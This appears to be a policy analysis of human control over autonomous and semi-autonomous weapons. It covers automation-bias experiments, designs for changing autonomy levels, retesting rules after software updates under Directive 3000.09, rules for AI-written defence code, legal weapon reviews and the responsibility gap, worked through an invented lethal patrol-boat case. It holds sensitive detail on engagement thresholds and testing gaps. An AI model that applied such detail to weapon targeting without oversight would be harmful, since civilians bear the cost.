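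The drone experiment fits the distinction between analysing and choosing, since the software identified targets and people decided what to do about them. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested a similar division with a weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when a computer found and identified the target but they kept control of the weapon's release than they did under full automation. The paper recommends that pilots keep the final decision to release weapons because this improves their performance, whereas the ICRC's reasons are legal and moral.

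### Do people approve whatever the software suggests?

Leaving the choice to a person is useful only if that person sometimes refuses. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes Army and Navy air defence among its examples.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background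 in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

However, changing an answer isn't always a mistake. Participants got 53 per cent right in the practice rounds, hardly better than chance, and someone who can't tell the aircraft apart may be reasonable to accept advice.

Future officers did better on the same task. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong suggestion in 3.9 per cent of their answers and the public in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Counting only wrong advice, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time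 and the public 18.2 per cent.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and interpret this as distrust of algorithms. But they appear to have counted every unchanged answer after correct advice as a rejection. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 rounds, the 229 counted as rejections would mean that cadets refused good advice almost nine times out of ten. More likely, their first answer was already right in most of those 229 rounds.

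The cadets also scored 77 per cent in practice, so they were already much better at the task. The researchers adjusted for this and still found a difference, which they think may come from military education and training in AI. That would support the organisational view. The older result still holds for the public, but it may exaggerate the danger among trained officers. But the cadets had only one thing to do, and nobody knows how often they would have accepted wrong advice while also running five boats.

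### Who should change the level?

A system can change level by itself, propose the change to the operator, or wait to be told.

| Design | What the operator has to do | Main advantage | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system changes level by itself | Notice the change | It helps someone too busy to ask | She acts as if the old level still applied |
| The system proposes a change | Judge the proposal and answer | She knows about every change she approved | Proposals pile up, or she approves them unread |
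| The system waits to be told | Notice that she needs help and request it | She picks the moment | She is too busy to make the request |

Lockheed Martin (2025) simulated several kinds of fuel problem on a Stalker drone in a trial announced that December. Within seconds, software on the ground worked out new plans and displayed them as proposals to the operator, who could discuss them with a chat assistant. After the operator chose one, the software gave the Stalker's tasks to a second drone, an Alta X, and ordered the Stalker back to base.

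This division of labour is sensible because the software does the calculation, which people do slowly, and the operator learns about the change by choosing it. But the company published no figures on how long operators took, how often they chose badly or whether they could have done as well alone. Operators can also choose only from the plans the software generates, so they may miss a better one. The arrangement also depends on a working link, because the planning took place on the ground.

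No experiment described here compared all three designs directly, but together the results favour having the software propose any change that would let it choose actions, particularly the use of a weapon. Mode confusion is less likely when the operator has approved the change, and the cadets' results suggest that trained people can turn down bad suggestions. The software can reasonably step in by itself to help find or identify things, provided that it announces the change as it did in the drone experiment. An operator who has not been following a task needs time to catch up, so before handing the task back, the software should warn her and wait for her to accept, unless it can no longer do the task at all.

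Better signals could make the announcements easier to notice. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people supervised autonomous ground and air vehicles and received visual warnings, touch warnings or both. Those who got touch warnings, with or without visual ones, rated their awareness higher than those who got only visual warnings, and their workload was no greater. This weakens the case for the older pessimism about monitoring, although people may misjudge their own awareness.

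Proposals stop working when they arrive faster than the operator can judge them. Suppose the operator of five boats needs 15 seconds to read a proposal, check the chart and answer. If each boat sends one every two minutes, she spends 37.5 seconds of every minute answering, which leaves 22.5 seconds for everything else. If each sends one every minute, five arrive per minute and she can answer only four. After ten minutes she is ten proposals behind, a new one waits two and a half minutes for her attention, and she will be tempted to approve them unread.

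They also fail when a single decision can't wait. A craft travelling at 25 knots covers 193 metres in those 15 seconds, almost all of the 200 metres at which the patrol boat's collision rule takes over. A proposal to turn away would come too late, so the boat has to turn by itself and notify her afterwards.

Bainbridge drew similar boundaries. If a process can run safely for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can take over. If it can fail within a few seconds, it needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Between those limits, she suggests that operators practise their responses until these become automatic, and that the machine do whatever the operators don't have time for.

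Designers of a system that proposes actions must therefore decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer. An aircraft with a fuel problem can fly home by default. But if silence counted as consent to use a weapon, the system could raise its own level of autonomy whenever the operator was too busy to object.

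## Can testing keep up with software that changes after approval?

A software update can change how drone boats behave, making what their operator has learned about them out of date. It can also make the boats' test results out of date, because they came from the earlier software. But if nobody may change the software, its faults can't be fixed. Computer scientists argued over this problem in the 1980s, when the US government wanted software to run a defence against nuclear missiles.

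### Parnas and the missile shield

In 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was meant to destroy incoming missiles using sensors and weapons in orbit and on the ground, with little time for people to intervene. Mohr (1985) reports in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that the program's managers asked nine scientists to advise on its computing for $1,000 a day each. One of them, a software engineer with long experience of military aircraft, resigned in June 1985 and submitted eight essays explaining why.

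*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins with the difference between software and older kinds of machine. In an analogue circuit working within its normal range, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer who has tested a few values can trust the ones between them. Software can fail between tested values. For example, a program may handle speeds of 24 and 26 knots correctly but fail at exactly 25 because a programmer wrote "more than" where the specification required "at least". Large programs also have far too many states to test them all.

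Programmers therefore find and repair many faults after the software is in use. Parnas describes programmers who flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and notes about debugging on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. "It is only through such modifications that software becomes reliable," he writes. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software required extensive ground tests and then flight tests in near-battle conditions, and faults still appeared in combat.

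SDI's programmers could not have staged a realistic nuclear attack as a test, and a real one would have been over before they could repair the software. The software would also have relied on guesses about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of an attack. Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident that the system would work. Lin (1985), in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, also thought that reliable software for the task might be impossible. In 1988 a research arm of Congress found a significant probability of catastrophic software failure. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* reported this finding but rejected it.

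Some people hoped that "automatic programming" would let a computer write the software from a specification. Parnas replied that the phrase had only ever meant programming in a higher-level language than those available at the time. In the 1940s it referred to a program that punched the right holes in paper tape. People make mistakes in specifications too, and nobody had the information to write a trustworthy one for SDI.

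He was too pessimistic about the tools. He doubted that a radically different kind of automatic programming would become practical for such systems, but the US military now tells its units to use AI to write code. The longest programs he had seen proved correct had well under 500 lines. Researchers have since proved the correctness of the seL4 operating-system core, which is more than 20 times as long. But neither advance solves the problem he raised with specifications. For example, an AI that implemented Patriot's 2003 criteria without bugs would still have classified the British Tornado as a missile.

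### The Eastport reply

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, accepted much of his case in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985). It agreed that software of this size would always contain errors, and it did not expect automatic programming, mathematical proofs or AI to be enough on their own. But it thought the software could be built within several years if designers planned the whole system around it.

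Contractors had proposed a tightly coordinated system and treated the software as something they could add later. The panel preferred groups of satellites that acted largely on their own. Tight coordination stops two weapons from shooting at the same missile, for example, but the panel found that it improved performance by only about 20 per cent in certain cases and made the system harder to test.

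When a system's parts are only loosely coordinated, testers can infer how the whole will perform from tests of the parts. The Eastport Study Group compared this to America's nuclear missiles. If one type has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80 per cent of a larger number to hit, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's.

This reasoning applies better to a hardware fault, such as a cracked valve, than to a fault in shared software. If each of 100 interceptors has an independent 20 per cent chance of failing, about 80 will work in any attack. If all 100 instead run a program that fails in one attack out of five, the average is still 80, but none will work when the program fails. In 2025, more than a dozen US drone boats running the same autonomy software idled at the same time. The panel recommended extensive redundancy, which protects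 against a shared software fault only if the redundant systems run different software.

The United States never built the system, so neither side was proved right. But the panel and its former member agreed that software has to change after people start using it. The panel called continuous evolution "perhaps the most fundamental" requirement and proposed feeding simulated attacks through the deployed system to keep testing it.

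### What the directive requires after a change

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 applies its retesting rules to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The rules take effect after initial operational testing, in which testers assess a system under realistic conditions. Any later change must undergo "appropriate" tests to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must also identify any new operating states.

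The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, has discretion over much of the rest. The director can order separate tests for each new or revised state. A change to the state transition matrix, which lists the allowed moves from one state to another, may require a new operational test of the whole system.

An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Scharre called the addition of this requirement "particularly consequential". It applies only if the changes take the weapon outside its earlier approval, so the wording of that approval matters. An approval for "small attack craft in coastal waters" would allow many more later changes than one for "craft approaching this anchorage at more than 25 knots".

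Reviewers compare each change with the weapon that officials approved, not with last month's version. A navy that lowers its boat's threshold from 25 knots to 18, one knot at a time, therefore can't avoid review by calling each step small. However, someone has to keep a record of the steps.

| Change | New operating state? | Likely result under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a label on the operator's screen | No | Check that safety features still work |
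| Lower the altered boat's threshold from 25 to 18 knots | No | The same check; senior review only if officials consider the difference substantial |
| Add an "under tow" state | Yes | Tests of the new state if the test office orders them, and perhaps of the whole boat |
| Let the original boat's gun fire while the link is down | Probably | Senior review, because the boat gains an autonomous mode |

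The lower threshold is the most worrying of these changes. The gun still locks when it should and the boat still avoids collisions, so every test of a safety feature may pass even though fishing boats now fall within the engagement rule.

The directive also requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. This requirement would cover the imagined earthquake, although the tests might not finish before the refugees sailed. The waiver for urgent cases applies to senior review but not to the retesting rules.

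### Counting operating states

A system with *n* operating states has *n*(*n* − 1) possible moves from one state to another. Forty states give 40 × 39 = 1,560 moves. Adding one more state adds 80, for a total of 1,640, because the system could move in either direction between the new state and each of the other 40. Designers forbid many of these moves, but testers still have to check that the forbidden ones can't happen.

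If each check takes ten minutes, testing all 1,560 original moves takes 260 hours, while testing the 80 new ones takes just over 13. A programme manager in a hurry will want to test only the new ones. That is sound if adding the new state doesn't affect the others. But if a programmer also adjusted a timer that several states share, any of the original moves could now go wrong.

Some faults depend on the order of events. A boat may go safely from patrolling to circling, and from circling to returning, but fail when it makes both moves in a row because a timer has not reset. With 40 states there are 40 × 39 × 39 = 60,840 sequences of two moves, and a 41st state adds 4,760. Testing them all, at ten minutes each, would take more than a year of running day and night.

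Even the number of states depends on how engineers describe the system. The Department of Defense defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", where a vector is a list of values. The patrol boat has five states if engineers record only its activity. If they also record whether the link is up and whether the gun is locked, it has 20 states and 380 possible moves between them. A matrix can therefore look complete but omit the combination that causes an accident.

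### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a weapon completes *n* trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, testers can be fairly confident that the weapon fails less than once in 100 uses. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean trials, which takes 1,000 days at 30 trials a day. If the weapon fails once during testing, they need about 47,000 trials.

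Most test programmes fall far short of this. The X-62A's newer guardrail system went through 14 tests without a failure, which rules out only failure rates above about 19 per cent. Even a failure rate of one in 10,000 is not an especially strict standard for a weapon that encounters thousands of civilian craft.

The count of about 30,000 trials applies to one version of the software in one range of conditions. If programmers make a relevant change partway through, testers may have to start again. A weapon with weekly updates would need a trial every 20 seconds, day and night, to show the same failure rate for each version.

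Simulators can work at that speed, but they contain their builders' assumptions. If every friendly transponder in a simulator works, no number of runs will reproduce the Tornado case. The Eastport Study Group wanted several simulators and independent people to check them, so that a mistake in one would show up as a disagreement with the others.

Engineers can also keep some earlier test results valid by separating the software into parts. If a new route planner cannot affect the gun lock, earlier tests of the lock still count. Run-time assurance applies the same idea by putting a simple monitor around a complicated controller. A neural network that identifies targets is much harder to separate into parts, because retraining can change all of its parameters at once.

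The 2012 version of the directive required measures to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence". Scharre rightly described this as a softer requirement, but it is also more realistic, because no number of trials can ensure that a weapon will never fail.

### Installing a fix before testing it

The Department of Defense wants new software tested, but before it fields an autonomous weapon it also wants proof that programmers can correct faults quickly. A separate rule, which also covers semi-autonomous weapons, requires tests of whether autonomy algorithms can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The directive does not specify how much retesting an urgent correction needs.

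Delay can kill people, as it did in 1991, when corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day too late, but a hurried correction can also do harm. Suppose a weapon encounters 100 craft a day and has a fault that makes it wrongly attack one in 1,000. Engineers have a fix that would take ten days to test. If commanders wait, the weapon encounters another 1,000 craft and wrongly attacks one of them on average.

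A fix installed at once may contain a new fault. Suppose the new fault would cause ten times as many wrongful attacks as the existing one. With a 5 per cent chance of such a fault, the expected number over the ten days is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so installing the fix immediately is better than waiting. With a 20 per cent chance, the expected number is two, so waiting is better. The break-even point is 10 per cent.

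The choice changes again if crews can return to the old version. If they spot the new fault after one day and switch back, even the 20 per cent risk leads to only 0.38 wrongful attacks on average. If commanders can do without the weapon for ten days, they may also be able to suspend its engagement rule until the tests are finished.

An armed force can estimate these numbers only if it records how often its past fixes went wrong. That supports the organisational view, since two forces with identical weapons could reasonably make different choices. It also gives commanders a reason to practise reverting to old software before they need to.

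### How fast the software changes

The X-62A's engineers could fly a revised AI agent within hours because they left the jet's long-tested limits unchanged and it carried safety pilots, which an uncrewed weapon does not.

Teams have swapped one autonomy program for another during a flight on some newer uncrewed aircraft. This lets an air force choose the best program for each task and replace a supplier whose software performs poorly. But testing each program separately does not test the swap between them. If each program has 40 operating states, there are 2 × 40 × 39 = 3,120 possible transitions between states within the programs and 2 × 40 × 40 = 3,200 from one program to the other. Designers can remove most of the transitions between programs by allowing a swap only in one simple state, such as level flight with weapons locked.

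In Ukraine, drone makers update their software frequently because Russian jamming and decoys keep changing. If the enemy adapts every three weeks and a full retest takes three months, an approved version is about four adaptations behind when it reaches the units. So units learn much of what they know about the drones by using them, as the programmers Parnas described did with their software in Vietnam.

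In combat, a crew soon learns if a new software version misses more often, but it may never learn that the new version hit the wrong lorry if the video link failed before impact. Frequent updates can therefore improve a drone's hit rate while leaving it unclear whether the drone has become more dangerous to civilians.

An article in War on the Rocks suggests that programme offices try software early by building isolated computing areas into their aircraft and ships, where new programs could read live data but not control anything. A navy could run a new engagement rule this way for a month and see which vessels the system would have fired on. Aegis crews already do something similar when they activate their rules with the weapons disabled. The article also warns that small uncrewed platforms, which face lighter checks, will advance faster than crewed ones as AI speeds up programming. Those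 lighter checks are themselves a concern for human control, since many of these platforms carry weapons.

Political pressure also favours speed. President Trump told the military in June 2026 to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance to reform the long approval process for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

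In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, this office decides which changes need further tests, and it now has fewer people to make more of those decisions. The armed services have their own test organisations, and the cut does not prove that testers have missed anything.

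### Systems that learn after fielding

Retraining a machine-learning system modifies it, even if nobody edits the code. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, notes that training on the same data several times can produce different models. Testers therefore can't assume that a retrained model will behave like its predecessor, even if the training data hasn't changed.

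The manual requires test plans to specify when and how often developers train each model, including during testing. Without that information, testers could combine 200 results from one model with 200 from another and believe they had 400 trials of a single weapon. Testers must also keep a set of test data that developers never see. The set is supposed to grow over time, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the test by watching their scores.

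After a system is fielded, testers are to look for "data drift", in which the inputs gradually stop resembling the model's training data. Programme managers must set criteria for retesting in advance. The Department of Defense also wants testers to support ways of returning the system to an earlier version or a safer mode.

These rules are sensible, but the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train AI pilots for dogfights, so the exclusion covers some of the systems that most need such methods. Directive 3000.09's general retesting rules still apply to any excluded systems that become weapons.

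Testing is also harder when systems learn in the field. If ten drones each learn from their own missions, after a week there are ten different models that testers haven't approved. A force can avoid this by freezing the models in the field, collecting the drones' data at base, and training and testing one new version for every drone. The drones then adapt more slowly, but their operators know which version they are using.

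### The 2026 rules for AI-written code

AI can now write new versions of software faster than people can read them. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, encourages AI-assisted programming and sets conditions for it. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed it on 31 August, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

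The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" that must go through the same or similar review and security tests as code that people write. Before adding it to a program, developers must check it explicitly for logical errors, subtle bugs and effects on safety, among other things. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security. Developers and their teams remain "fully accountable" for the code's security, functionality and integrity.

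Teams must also record which AI models and versions they used to write or test the software, along with any significant datasets. If a model turns out to make a particular mistake, investigators can find the other programs it helped to write. Developers may use only approved AI tools and may not paste non-public code into an unapproved chatbot. Suppliers of approved tools must guarantee that they will not share government data or use it to train outside models.

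These rules apply to software throughout its life, but they do not cover research and early prototypes until these move into acquisition or operational use, for example when commanders send a prototype to the front. Experimental programs such as the X-62A's may therefore fall outside the rules.

The Department of War tells its teams to test continuously rather than treat testing as a "final gate". It wants automated tests to run with every code change and decisions to be made at the lowest practical level. Directive 3000.09 does use gates, mainly senior reviews. The two approaches can work together if automated tests flag the changes that need senior review. But automated tests would pass the 18-knot threshold unless someone had designed them to account for fishing boats.

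How well the requirement for human approval works depends on how well people review code they did not write. Pentagon guidance on Code.mil says generative AI shifts engineers "from creators to reviewers" and makes verification harder. In GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, the software modernisation lead at a Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren says teams there reject about 70 per cent of AI-generated code before it reaches production.

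That rate suggests that Dahlgren's reviewers do not simply approve what the AI proposes, but it does not show how many faults they miss. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 changes, of which 700 are faulty, and reviewers reject 95 per cent of the faulty ones and approve everything else. They reject 665 changes, about two thirds of the total, and approve 335. Of those approved, 35 are faulty, which is more than one in ten.

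Reviewers may also run out of time, because an AI can write code much faster than a person can check it. At 200 lines an hour, checking 10,000 lines takes 50 hours. Teams will be tempted to have another AI check the code. This can find many bugs, but if both models misread the specification in the same way, the faulty code will pass the tests. A person who knows what commanders wanted should therefore write or check at least the tests for the engagement rules.

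### Does a changed weapon need a new legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on protecting civilians, requires parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. The ICRC's guide to these reviews recommends that they include weapons modified after passing an earlier review.

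The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Taken literally, this covers changes as small as correcting a label, so in practice somebody must decide which changes could affect the lawyers' conclusion.

A software change that is trivial to program can be legally important. Lawyers might approve the altered patrol boat because few civilian craft nearby travel faster than 25 knots. Changing the threshold to 18 knots would undermine that reasoning, even though the programmer edits only one number. But a team could rewrite the whole navigation program without affecting the lawfulness of any attack.

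Lawyers can save time by approving a range of settings in advance. They might allow any threshold between 25 and 35 knots within a named area and require a new review for anything outside those limits. A staff officer could then raise the threshold the same day intelligence about faster attack craft arrived. This works for settings whose effects people understand, and it leaves a record of what the lawyers considered.

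A retrained target classifier is harder to handle, because its individual parameters have no meaning that a lawyer could assess. Lawyers could instead require each new model to perform at least as well as the old one, but a model can improve overall while getting worse at recognising protected objects. Suppose the old model misidentifies 200 of 10,000 test images, including one of the 100 that show ambulances. The new model misidentifies only 100, but 20 of them are ambulances. The overall error rate has halved, while the error rate for ambulances has risen from 1 to 20 per cent. Lawyers would therefore need separate results for ambulances and other protected objects, with enough test images of each to make the figures reliable.

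If a weapon keeps learning after launch, nobody intends any particular modification, so the directive's wording never clearly calls for a new review. The lawyers reviewing the weapon could approve only the method of learning and the limits on what that learning may change.

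## Who answers when the outcome departs from the rule?

When a weapon keeps learning after launch, lawyers have no fixed machine to review, and it may also be unclear whom to blame for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and influence its behaviour. If the machine rewrites its own rules as it runs, neither the maker nor the operator can fully do this. Matthias thought it unjust to blame them for behaviour they could neither foresee nor prevent, which may leave nobody to blame.

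Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and argued that neither the programmers, the commander nor the aircraft could fairly be blamed. The programmers may have warned that this could happen, and they can't predict the choices of a machine that learns. The commander's orders didn't determine whom the aircraft would attack. The aircraft can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

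Both arguments depend on a machine whose makers can't predict its behaviour. The imaginary patrol boat learns nothing and applies its 25-knot threshold the same way every time. But a fixed script can leave a different gap in responsibility, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to the outcome that none of them seems to have done enough to deserve the blame.

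### Four reasonable people

In March a staff officer writes an engagement rule for the altered patrol boat. While the link is down, the gun may fire on any craft within 800 metres that approaches at more than 25 knots and is not on the boat's list of identified vessels. The radio software keeps a vessel on that list for five minutes after its last identification signal. The officer checks a year of traffic and finds no civilian craft that would have met the rule's conditions.

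In June an engineer learns that the enemy disguises its attack boats by recording and replaying civilian signals, so he shortens the five minutes to one. His documents describe the list as a navigation aid, and every test of a safety feature passes.

In July the commander hears that an attack is likely and activates the rule. The approval file describes a month-long trial with the gun disabled, in which the boat never selected a civilian craft. The trial ended in May, before the engineer's change, but the file doesn't give the software version.

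That night jamming cuts the link. The operator, whose last picture showed empty water, reports the loss and works through her checklist. A launch then heads out at 28 knots, taking a doctor to a supply ship. The launch's transponder is on and sends a signal every 30 seconds, but the jamming blocks 40 per cent of them. The armed boat fires and kills two people.

Under the old setting, the boat had to miss ten signals in a row before it treated the launch as unidentified. If each signal has a 0.4 chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of that at any given moment is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Under the new setting, the boat had to miss only two, and the chance is 0.4² = 0.16, or about one in six. Jamming often comes in bursts, so the old setting was less safe than this calculation suggests, but the engineer still greatly increased the risk with a change that looked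 routine.

Matthias's argument does not apply to this case, because anyone who knew the rule, the setting and the rate of jamming could have worked out the danger on paper, although nobody knew all three.

### Command, state and developer

Defenders of the delegation view usually say the commander is responsible. The Cove cites Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty on protecting civilians, as the legal basis for holding people accountable for AI-assisted strikes. Article 86 covers superiors who knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach. They are responsible if they did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it.

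The boat is not a subordinate who can commit a crime, an objection Human Rights Watch raised in *Mind the Gap* (2015). The commander could be held directly responsible for his own decision to activate the weapon if he had ignored a warning, but he had none.

Armed forces can also hold commanders to a stricter standard. A navy may remove a captain whose ship runs aground even if the captain was asleep. Applying this standard to the boat would ensure that someone answered for the deaths and give the next commander a reason to check the software version. But losing a command is a much milder penalty than prison, partly because it doesn't require proof of guilt.

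The state can answer even when no individual is at fault. Article 91 of the same treaty makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable for compensation if it violates the laws of war. But an attack by people who reasonably believed their target was lawful may not violate those laws. Governments sometimes pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States did when it agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on Iran Air Flight 655. Such payments help the families, but they do not by themselves make anyone correct a rule.

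The third reply puts duties on developers, who should build weapons carefully and warn of known dangers. The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on AI-written code holds developers accountable for what they deliver. Victims can do much less to hold them to account. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from lawsuits over a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that faithfully programmed the boat's rule would have a strong defence. When families of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and companies involved in building Aegis, an appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat.

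Some philosophers don't think the supposed responsibility gap is special, since bridges collapse and patients die without anyone being to blame. Sparrow would answer that the boat was built to kill, and that people who kill on purpose owe the dead more than an account of what went wrong. If one accepts his premise, compensation and software fixes do not close the gap.

An armed force can make the gap much smaller before anyone dies by requiring one named officer to confirm, before each activation, that the assumptions behind the engagement rule still hold for the installed software. If an officer had held this duty in July and skipped the check, that officer would be to blame. The duty is fair only if the officer has the time to check and the authority to refuse, because an officer without both would be a scapegoat.

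### Does blame fall on the nearest operator?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people often solve the problem of many hands by blaming the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish describes operators who absorb the blame for a failure even though they had little control over the system. Blaming them protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Three Mile Island, where early explanations stressed the operators' mistakes more than the confusing instruments.

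If Elish is right, investigators in the invented case will start with the operator on watch. Her name is in the log, and reporters will ask why she didn't stop the boat. She couldn't, because she had no link to it, but an inquiry that examines only the last half hour may focus on how quickly she worked through her checklist.

An operator can take the blame for an accident that several parties helped cause. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. US investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone and also faulted the company's safety practices. She was at fault, but the criminal case dealt with only part of what had gone wrong.

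The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 give Elish's argument mixed support. US Central Command cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado, the opposite of what her argument suggests. But its finding did not settle who should answer for the overly broad criteria, the missing codes or the crews' training.

The reprimand an Army board recommended after the loss of the F/A-18 is much closer to the pattern Elish describes. Some criticism was reasonable because the tactical director should have known that the batteries were in automatic mode, but other people had designed a system in which making a launcher ready could cause it to fire.

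Neither case was unpredictable in Matthias's sense. Pre-war tests had already exposed Patriot's misclassifications, and an inquiry that had begun with those tests might have reached officials far from the launcher. On the organisational view, inquiries should change institutions, but by Hawley's account the Army changed too little.

### What an inquiry would need to see

Investigators can't trace responsibility through several offices without records of what each one did. In the invented case, they would need at least the following records.

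| Record | What it would establish |
|---|---|
| Software version, in the trial and on the night | The trial used the version from before the June change |
| Active rule and every setting it depends on | The boat kept vessels on its list for one minute |
| Operating state and link status, with times | The boat was in its lost-link mode when it fired |
| Who changed each setting, why, and who approved it | An engineer made the change, and no one who knew the engagement rule reviewed it |
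| Sensor and radio data before the shot | The boat missed the launch's last two signals |
| What the commander and operator saw | The approval file gave no version, and the operator's screen was blank |

If investigators had only the speed and range data, they would conclude that the rule had worked as written. The fourth record would lead them to the missing review.

Storage is a minor obstacle. If the boat records 50 eight-byte values ten times a second, it produces 14.4 megabytes an hour. Camera footage takes far more space, but the boat could save just the minutes before each shot. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own recorder, and without a link it can't send the last part of its log, so investigators may have only the wreckage as evidence of its final seconds. The unit launching it should therefore store the software version, rule and settings beforehand.

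Outdated data can matter as much as outdated software. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled a military facility, reportedly because its data was outdated, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. An inquiry into such a strike would need to establish when someone last confirmed the label and whether the people who approved the attack could see that date.

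The Cove suggests collecting some of this information as part of the decision. Its article for Australian officers describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to approve a strike that a coalition partner's AI recommends. The operator would read out the recommendation, the software's confidence score, the model's identifier and a flag about the origin of its data. The commander would acknowledge each item before giving approval. Afterwards, the unit would file a review that names the model and the evidence people used to check its recommendation.

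This would take little time and produce a useful record. But a commander can't learn from a model's identifier alone what its last update changed. In the invented case, the commander could have read out the right version number and still known nothing about the one-minute setting, unless somebody had linked that version to the trial.

Full records can also make people less candid if they expect investigators to use the records to punish them. The US Air Force deals with this by running two separate inquiries after a serious accident. Safety investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality so that they will admit mistakes, while the other investigation produces a report for public and legal use. Forces that want operators to report near misses with autonomous weapons will probably need to separate their inquiries in a similar way.

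### The rules in December 2026

Current US policy places responsibility mainly on the people who use a weapon. The Department of Defense requires those who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. This requirement covers the commander and operator in the invented case. The rule-writer and the engineer are subject to separate requirements for design and testing, which do not determine who is responsible for a death.

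A Pentagon official gave NOTUS a similar account in June 2026, saying that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. The official also said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator had always been in the loop, though the directive does not require this. Anyone who relied on the official's statement would expect an operator to have been in the loop for every shot, and would probably blame that operator.

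NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), ordered an update of the directive. The update had not been made public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the one to use. CSIS notes that the memorandum puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time.

NSPM-11 gives some indication of what the update must contain. It requires AI adoption to respect the chain of command and calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Its accountability section makes commanders and agency heads at every level responsible for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. It doesn't assign responsibility for a mistaken strike or create any right that a victim could enforce in court. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, so some of the new policy will stay secret.

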